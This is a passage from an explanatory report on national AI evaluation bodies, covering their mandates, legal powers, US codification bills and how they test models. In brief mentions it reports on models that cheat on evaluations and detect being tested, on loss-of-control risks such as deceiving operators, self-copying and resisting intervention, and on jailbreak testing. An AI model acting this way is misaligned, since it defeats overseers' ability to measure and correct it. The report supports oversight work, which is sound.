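# National AI standards and evaluation bodies: what they do, what powers they hold, and how they could grow

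## What national AI evaluation bodies are and where they came from

A national AI evaluation body is a government unit that mainly tests advanced AI models and develops ways to test them. The British government launched the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. By 2026, nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. Most of these bodies are small. They can advise ministers and publish findings, but they generally cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

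The British and American bodies have both been renamed. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. The American body, the US center for short, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers over developers.

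### Standards, evaluations and regulation

Dealing with a risky product involves three jobs. Writing a standard means setting out how to measure or do something. Evaluating means measuring a particular product. Regulating means compelling the maker to act on the result.

Car crash testing, a comparison that appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), involves standards, evaluation and regulation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The written test procedure is a standard. It sets details such as the speed and the type of dummy, so that two laboratories testing the same car should get about the same results. Crashing a particular model is an evaluation. The agency regulates when it uses its legal power, for instance to order a recall. Because one agency does all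 three, car buyers have little reason to distinguish between them.

The distinction matters more with AI, because the American and British bodies write standards and evaluate models but do not regulate. NIST's news list in December 2026 had examples of both jobs. The US center was writing a standard, a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", which is roughly how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The draft was open for public comment until February 2027. In April 2026 the center had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download. NIST does not regulate AI, so it cannot order DeepSeek to change anything or order a developer to follow the guide.

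British ministers made the same distinction from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator". The paper defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, and added that it was neither a pass/fail test nor a condition for release. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

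Part of the reason is technical, in that the tests could not have supported an official certificate of safety. Getting a model to write working attack code shows that it can do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt or better software around the model might have succeeded. The department's 2023 list of research problems already included this "evaluation-capability gap", and the department warned that evaluations might never establish the limits of what a system can do.

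### Why governments wanted their own testers

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The companies' safety research also lacked a common standard of quality or consistency. A minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon largely had to rely on what the developer said.

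Access to classified information gave governments a second reason. To judge whether a model's advice about a weapon is right, a tester has to know the right answer, and states classify much of that knowledge. The department concluded that only governments could run evaluations on national security questions. That is probably a little too strong, since developers do test whether their own models can help with biology and cyberattacks, though they cannot check those tests against classified information.

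The department also saw a use for a public body that could gather information from AI developers and pass on whatever was safe to share. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell one another, and in 2023 they had no clear way to tell the government either. Ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from progress in AI, because they thought officials who did not understand the technology would regulate it badly.

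The subjects they chose for early testing were broad:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biology and chemistry
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- loss of control, meaning that a system might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene

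Ministers set up the institute because officials could not see what was happening inside the companies, but the institute depended on those same companies for access. Leading developers had pledged to give the institute's predecessor priority access, and the department could say only that it would seek the same for the institute. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also decide how much to grant. Much of the later debate about mandatory evaluation is about whether voluntary access is good enough.

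### From a British taskforce to an international network

The UK acted first. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced the body that became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In July the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading American companies. At the end of October President Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which assigned some of its tasks to the Commerce Department.

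Both efforts came together days later at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the American institute there on 1 November (Rappler, *US to launch AI safety institute*). The next day NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a consortium that would help the institute develop ways of evaluating AI. The British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, leaving the taskforce's other duties, such as finding public-sector uses for AI, with the department. According to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*, the countries present agreed on an ambition to invest in public testing capacity, share results where relevant, and work with companies on testing models before and after release.

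The British institute inherited a team of researchers, and running evaluations came first among its functions. The American institute began in a standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the lead on evaluating the most advanced models, but its specific tasks were to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide testing environments for researchers. Neither government passed a statute to create its institute.

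Other countries followed within about a year. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare evaluation methods, and in 2026 they met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference.

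### The renamings

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the first change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. "Safety" became "security", and the institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images with AI. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. But the same announcement ruled out a focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been one of the institute's original subjects. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He kept loss of control within the institute's scope, writing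 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, treated the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess what advanced models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. His account fits the announced work better, though AI Now was right that the UK institute had moved closer to the security services. The government has since moved it to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as part of breaking up the science and technology department. The Cabinet Office set out the move in *Machinery of Government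 changes* (2026), published in July.

The American renaming of June 2025 went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made the center the government's main point of contact with industry for testing, and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The new list of tasks dropped authenticating AI-generated content and added comparing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

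The center kept testing for some of the gravest risks, but its broader purpose shifted from safety towards competition. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center. Two concerned security: the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The other three were the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China.

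An outsider can learn much less from the latest American name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, though Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The tasks listed on the center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The White House did tighten its control over the center that autumn, but through measures other than the renaming.

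Related groups were meanwhile dropping the word "safety" from their names. In December 2025 the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members presented the change as a closer focus on the science of testing, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that NIST's consortium dropped the word in May 2026 and took up innovation and adoption alongside measurement.

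### Three types of body

The network's members differ in what they can do with a test result and in whether they have their own testing staff, so it helps to group them by these two features.

The US center and UK AISI are advisory testers. Their staff test models and give the results to the developer, to other parts of government and sometimes to the public. If a test finds something alarming, they can try to persuade the developer to fix it. An order to fix it would have to come from another authority, if one has that power.

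The EU AI Office is a regulator with technical staff. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. Its staff may run or commission much the same tests as their British counterparts, but the results can become evidence in a case against a company and lead to a fine.

Elsewhere, governments have mostly built on institutions they already had. Japan placed its institute, which coordinates work across ministries, in a public agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. France's institute brings together several public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory. This is a cheap and quick way to start, and it draws on people who already know how to test things. But the host has other work to do, and a coordinator may have few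 testers of its own.

These categories overlap. The US center also sits inside a host organization, and the EU AI Office does a good deal of coordinating. Still, advice on "strengthening" these bodies does not carry over easily from one country to another, because different types of body need different things. An advisory testing body would need new legal powers to run mandatory evaluations, while a regulator that already has those powers may have too few staff who can run the tests.

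### Terms from laws and budgets

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government acknowledged in 2023 that the term's meaning was contested. Laws need a more precise definition, so each one sets its own criteria for which models it covers.

Many draw it with *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, a rough estimate is

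training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer.

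A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute measures effort rather than ability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. A rule can instead apply to models based on what they can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 does this for cyber capabilities, using a classified threshold, but somebody then has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies.

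In the American proposals, an *authorization* is legal permission to spend up to a certain sum on a purpose, and an *appropriation* is the separate law that provides the money. An evaluation body can spend only what Congress appropriates, which could be $10 million a year, or nothing, even if Congress has authorized $50 million.

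## The legal basis of each body and what it is required to do

Neither the US center nor UK AISI is established by statute, so each government can redirect or close its body by announcement, which is also how the bodies were created. South Korea, by contrast, names its safety institute in its AI law. Some members of Congress want to establish the US center in law too, which is known as codification. A statute would make the center much harder to abolish but not necessarily more powerful, and the main bills expressly deny it any power over companies.

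### The US center's mandate from 2023 to 2025

The most durable part of the center's legal basis is a section on AI in NIST's governing law that predates the center. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added it, according to the notes in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code. The section requires NIST to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It does not mention a testing center or give NIST the right to inspect anyone's model. It is broad enough to let a Commerce Secretary run a team of evaluators inside NIST, but it does not require the Secretary to do so.

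President Biden's order of October 2023 gave NIST more specific jobs, including writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order's one compulsory power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Under that power, developers had to report very large training runs and the results of their red-team tests to the Commerce Department. The order did not create the AI Safety Institute, which Gina Raimondo announced two days later.

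Because of this separation, the reporting duty lost its legal basis as soon as President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived. It could still operate under NIST's general authority, though it no longer had a presidential order behind its work.

Howard Lutnick gave the center a new mandate in a statement that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates to 3 June. He cited President Trump's direction but no statute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's list of tasks limits the center to voluntary agreements with developers and to leading "unclassified" evaluations. For classified work it has to cooperate with other parts of government, and the statement names the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies among its partners.

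The following month, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that the center also evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, look for vulnerabilities in foreign systems, and study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The plan lists these tasks under "Recommended Policy Actions". Such recommendations matter a lot inside an executive agency because they show what the president wants, but they create no legal duty.

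Legally, then, the center has to do very little. No statute requires it to test any model. Congress has acknowledged the center when setting its budget, but an appropriation lasts a year and does not define the center's purpose.

### What H.R. 9363 would require

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with four cosponsors, one of them a Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The committee worked from a replacement text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and the details below come from that version unless otherwise stated.

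The proposed law would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST and three months to appoint its director. Once the law was in force, the Secretary would need Congress's approval to close the center.

The bill lists what the director "shall" do:

- evaluate and improve security against seven kinds of threat, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and model extraction (copying a model, for instance by querying it many times)
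- set up a process through which developers can agree to classified or unclassified evaluations
- evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries
- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards, and find out whether developers are adopting them
- compare the progress of AI in the United States and in adversary countries

All of these duties fall on the center. The director must offer developers a way to volunteer for testing, but a developer can refuse. If every developer refused, the center would still have to evaluate American systems, using whatever access it could get as an ordinary customer. The mention of classified evaluations widens the center's role, since Lutnick gave it the lead only on unclassified ones.

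Much depends on which systems count as "covered", but the bill leaves the definition to NIST, which would have 180 days after enactment to publish it. In the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 16 June, the term was "covered frontier system", and NIST's head, acting through the center's director, could define it without consulting any other agency. The committee's version refers to "covered artificial intelligence systems", meaning those with implications for national or economic security, and requires NIST to coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The new term could reach well beyond the most advanced models, but the center would have less control over its definition. The committee's version also omits the draft's duties to publish the standards and guidelines and to consult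 developers first.

The director would gain a guaranteed place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center now has no legal right to either. The Secretary could also study moving the center out of NIST.

The bill would let the Secretary appoint up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules, on salaries as high as the Vice President's. The cap of 15 applies only to these appointments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

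The confidentiality clause may be the most consequential part of the bill. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could not publish it without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or Tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. If a company handed over internal tests showing that its new model gives useful help with a nerve agent, the center could warn the company and brief the White House, but a state regulator could not use those results to act against the company.

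There is a good argument for this restriction, because a company with no duty to share information will share more if it can't be used as evidence against the company. The drawback is that officials could learn of a danger and be unable to use what they learned to regulate it. It is also unclear whether the rule covers results that the center produces itself when it tests a model on loan from a developer. Congress would probably have to settle that question before adding any mandatory evaluation scheme to this law, and might have to repeal the restriction on regulatory use.

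Under a separate clause, the section gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The committee's version left out several other disclaimers that were in the June draft, including one that denied new regulatory authority to any other government department. This probably makes little practical difference, since nothing else in the bill creates such authority.

The whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in early 2027, its protection of the center would end in early 2032, before the end of the next president's term. The center would then depend on the Commerce Secretary's goodwill again unless Congress renewed the law.

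The committee made three additions by voice vote, covering standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The last is arguably the biggest change, because it would require the center to track how much AI was speeding up its own development. Representative Valerie Foushee, the bill's Democratic cosponsor, withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments.

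### What the Senate bill would require

U.S. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, propose a different kind of center in the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952). Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, and testing models would be one of its many tasks.

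The bill lists 17 functions. Several resemble the center's present work, such as cataloging existing evaluation methods and assessing their quality. Others would extend its work well beyond frontier models. The center would have to list priority occupations for AI training, examine how agencies could use AI against fraud, and develop tools for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, a subject close to one that Lutnick had dropped from its tasks. Two functions closely follow the Action Plan: helping federal agencies run their own evaluations and holding meetings twice a year to share evaluation methods. Senator Young's office (2026) presented the bill as reflecting the plan's priorities.

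The first function includes the voluntary principle. The center would assess systems using information that is public or that someone has chosen to provide. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, it would examine "safeguards and best practices". Hands-on security testing appears mainly in a separate program that NIST and the Energy Department would run together, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. Developers could volunteer their models for that program. It would end after seven years, but the section establishing the center has no expiry date.

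The Senate bill also protects company information differently. The company would decide what was confidential, and only the company and the center could see it, though the center could release aggregated information with names removed. Under the House bill, the center could tell an intelligence agency what a developer had disclosed, but nobody could use that information as a basis for regulation. Read literally, the Senate text would bar the center from sharing confidential information with any agency. Removing names would do little to hide a company's identity, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one had the problem.

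The Senate bill would raise the existing NIST-wide limit on special expert appointments from 15 to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035. The House bill would create 15 places for the center alone, so the Senate's higher limit would not necessarily give the center more experts.

The Senate bill provides that the NIST director would gain no new enforcement authority. Both bills would therefore leave the center as an adviser.

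A third proposal is weaker still. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included a section on the center in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a long U.S. House bill that also covers deepfakes, whistleblowers and education. NIST would have to establish the center only if money was available, and the center's activities "may include" evaluations, so a director could comply without running any. Unlike the other two bills, Lieu's would give staff, outside researchers and the public a confidential and anonymous way to report breaches of scientific integrity. The section would last six years.

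### What has happened to the bills

An earlier attempt at codification, in 2024, failed. A House committee reported out a bill to establish a similar center, but Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) shows no floor action after that. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the Young-Cantwell bill that year. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, resisted.

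The new Senate bill was introduced on 26 February 2026 and went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. In August, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the 29–0 committee vote as the latest House action on H.R. 9363. The text approved in June was not meant to be final. Obernolte said he expected to have a better idea of the right funding level by the time the bill was ready for the floor.

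AI legislation became harder to pass in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was hard to reach while Trump remained opposed to regulation. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with the president, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

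A bill that regulates nobody should be easier to pass than those were, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that few members object to the center itself. But Obernolte has also been working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would combine codification with provisions on frontier model safety and override many state AI laws, Roll Call reported in June. Overriding state law is far more divisive than codifying a testing center, so codification could take a long time if it moves only as part of that package.

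### The United Kingdom: a unit without a statute

UK AISI is part of a government department, like a policy team, and has no separate legal identity. The Cabinet Office employs its staff and signs its contracts, and ministers answer for it in Parliament.

Ministers could create UK AISI without an Act of Parliament because the British government can do many of the things a private person can do, provided no statute forbids them. It can hire researchers, buy computers and make agreements with companies. Because UK AISI relies on this principle, it has no more power than a private person to demand a company's documents, enter its offices or fine it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, exists under an Act of 2002, and the Online Safety Act 2023 lets it demand information from online services and penalise them. UK AISI has no equivalent to either law.

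The arrangement has suited ministers, who in about three years created UK AISI out of a taskforce, renamed it, took bias out of its scope and moved it to another department, all without a vote on legislation. A statutory body could not have changed so fast, but it could have resisted a change that its experts thought was a mistake, which UK AISI is badly placed to do.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, to seek suitable legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle said in November 2024 that he intended to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. Either reform could be made without the other, since the first would secure access to models and the second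 would protect the institute from its own government. The American codification bills are meant to achieve only something like the second.

The government has not produced the promised bill. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international compact that would include independent checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. On that timetable, UK AISI will probably have no statutory basis for at least most of 2027.

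### South Korea and Japan: AI laws with different roles for the tester

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The institute's work under the Act includes analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The institute had opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.

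The word "may" gives the minister clear legal authority to run the institute but no evident duty to keep it open. The minister also holds the compulsory powers. Developers of systems above a training-compute threshold must assess and reduce risks, and the minister can demand documents, send officials to investigate suspected breaches and order corrections. Ignoring such an order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. The institute's role is to supply expertise to the people who hold these powers.

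Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, makes the government responsible for research, guidelines and the investigation of cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. Officials can give companies guidance and advice, and companies have a general duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties. Japanese companies may well follow official advice anyway, so lawyers used to American or European enforcement could underestimate the Act. The Act does not establish the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The agency has its own statute, which gives it a legal security that the institute lacks.

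### Bodies created by executive decision

Canada, Singapore, Australia, India and France have all relied on executive decisions, in rather different settings.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, with research programmes run by the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation. A bill then before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have put legal duties on the makers of high-impact systems, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The institute continued because it did not depend on the bill, but it lost the prospect of working alongside an AI regulator.

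Singapore's university-based institute, which the government designated in 2024, works on testing, safer model design, checks on AI-generated content, and policy. University researchers have academic freedom that ministry staff lack, but they are also further from officials who could act on a bad result.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 as part of the federal industry department. Its job is to monitor and test advanced AI and to advise ministers and existing regulators. A week later the government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead of a new AI Act. If the institute finds a dangerous product, it has to look for a regulator whose current powers cover the problem, for example in consumer protection or privacy.

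India's IT ministry announced an institute in January 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a government spending programme. The institute's central office coordinates projects at universities and other research bodies. Because the institute is part of this programme, it depends on the ministry's decision to continue the programme.

France set up its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. The Prime Minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead it jointly, and its public member bodies keep the powers they already had. The government could dissolve INESIA without closing any laboratories, so it would be easy to end, but most of the expertise would survive.

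### China

In China, the body that represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes is separate from the authorities that control companies. That body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was launched in February 2025 and is a network of universities, research institutes and state-linked organisations. It has no known power to compel developers.

Interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, stronger powers than any the American or British testers hold. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm, and during an inspection it must explain matters such as the source of its training data. These powers focus heavily on content, including political content, so they are a poor guide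 to how thoroughly China tests for risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

### The mandates compared

The EU AI Office is in the table for comparison. The European Commission created it through a decision in January 2024, and its legal powers come from the AI Act.

| Body | Instrument | Parent body | Listed duties | Compulsory powers | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center, at present | Commerce Secretary's statement of June 2025, resting on NIST's general authority | NIST | Voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations, guidelines, assessment of foreign systems | None | The Commerce Secretary or the President |
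| US center under H.R. 9363 (proposed) | Act of Congress | NIST | Classified and unclassified evaluations, security work, support for standards, comparison with adversaries | None | Congress; the law expires after five years |
| US center under S. 3952 (proposed) | Act of Congress | NIST | 17 functions, mostly voluntary guidance, methods and tools | None | Congress |
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office | Evaluations, safety research, information sharing | None | The Prime Minister and ministers |
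| EU AI Office | Commission decision; AI Act | European Commission | Supervision of general-purpose AI models | Information demands, evaluations and fines, through the Commission | The Commission can reorganise it; EU legislators would have to remove the powers |
| South Korea's institute | AI Basic Act | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Risk analysis, evaluation methods, standards research, international cooperation | None of its own; the science minister can investigate and order corrections | Probably the minister, since the Act permits the institute but does not clearly require it |
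| Japan's institute | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, guidance, coordination across ministries | None | The government |
| Canada's institute | Government decision | Federal industry department | Safety research, testing, international cooperation | None | The government |
| Singapore's institute | Government designation | Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing, model design, content and policy | None | The government can withdraw the designation |
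| Australia's institute | Government decision | Federal industry department | Monitoring, testing, advice to ministers and regulators | None | The government |
| India's institute | Ministry programme | IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Coordination of safety research | None | The ministry |
| France's INESIA | Government decision | Joint leadership by the security secretariat and the enterprise directorate | Coordination of evaluation and security research | None of its own; members keep theirs | The government |
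| China's association | Agreement among member institutions, with state support | None formally; a network | Research exchange and international representation | None; the internet regulator holds them | Its members or the state |

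## How a government body tests an AI model

The American and British bodies cannot compel developers to cooperate, so they usually need a voluntary agreement before they can test a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) in depth. Staff then choose a risk, set the model tasks related to it, give it tools and repeated attempts, and compare its score with those of human experts or earlier models. The results became harder to interpret in 2026 because models cheat on the tests and sometimes detect that they are being tested.

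### The agreement and the access it brings

The British government has memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. Microsoft reached an agreement with AISI in May 2026 on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. The US center, CAISI, has tested models under similar voluntary agreements. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May 2026 without explanation, but CAISI continued testing.

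These agreements matter mainly for the kind of access they give testers. A tester who uses the public interface has the same access as any customer, with filters screening requests and answers. This is the right way to test the filters but a poor way to find out what the model could do for a criminal who got past them, because when a request is refused, the tester can't tell whether the model could have fulfilled it.

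Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask the developer to switch the filters off. CAISI, the US center, did this with three American models that it compared with a Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The American models still had their trained tendency to refuse requests, so even these scores may be somewhat low.

Deeper access would include the developer's internal documents and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for its study *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Evaluators could use internal documents to answer questions that are hard to settle by testing, such as whether the training data contained the test questions.

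A government body can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without an agreement with the developer. CAISI, the US center, downloads the weights of Chinese models from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs the models on its own cloud servers. To check that it has set a model up properly, it repeats a test for which the developer has published a score. Running the models itself makes CAISI independent of the developers, but it warns that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

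Testers lose some of that freedom before a model's weights are released. In July 2026, the British and American bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its open-weight release. They ran only a small selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

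### From a risk to a set of tasks

The international network of evaluation bodies (NAAIMES) published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises testers to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. They should then define the ability they want to measure and justify the claim that their tasks measure it. For example, a model that answers exam questions about network security might still be unable to break into a computer network. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises testers with few resources to first ask what decision the result will inform and which results would change it.

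What each body tests also follows from its mandate. UK AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and it studies persuasion and whether a model would sabotage safety research. The US center's main set of tests includes mathematics and abstract reasoning, which aren't dangers in themselves, because the center also has to measure how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

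Testers have developed cyber tasks further than most, and these come in several forms:

- In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a computer system.
- ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, presents 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets towards a working attack.
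- A cyber range is a simulated network. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and a model needs 32 steps to go from a first look around to control of the whole network.

Capture-the-flag challenges test separate skills, while the cyber range tests whether a model can keep a long operation going, which is closer to what a real attacker has to do.

Other subjects rely more on written questions. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open-ended ones need a marking guide, and often a second AI model marks them. NAAIMES advises testers to check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement. It also warns that automation can lead testers to focus on whatever is easy to score.

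A good task can stop being useful in two ways. If the questions are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model's score will overstate its ability. Once the best models all score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them. One way the US center addresses the first problem is with PortBench, its own private test. Models have to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works.

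### Drawing out the model's full ability

Evaluators try to find out what a model could do for a determined user, a step they call elicitation. They would learn little from asking one question and recording the answer, so they put the model inside an agent scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try something else. They also adjust the instructions, allow the model more time, and repeat the task.

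If testers put little effort into this stage, they understate the risk, because an attacker may try harder than they did. Even a small change to the test can affect the results. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when the center left out a short formatting instruction that Z.ai, the model's developer, recommends.

Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can process in one attempt. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was still improving as it approached the limit, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* predicts that it would have done better with more tokens. A limit of 10 million tokens would have made the model appear less capable.

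The case for repeated attempts is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

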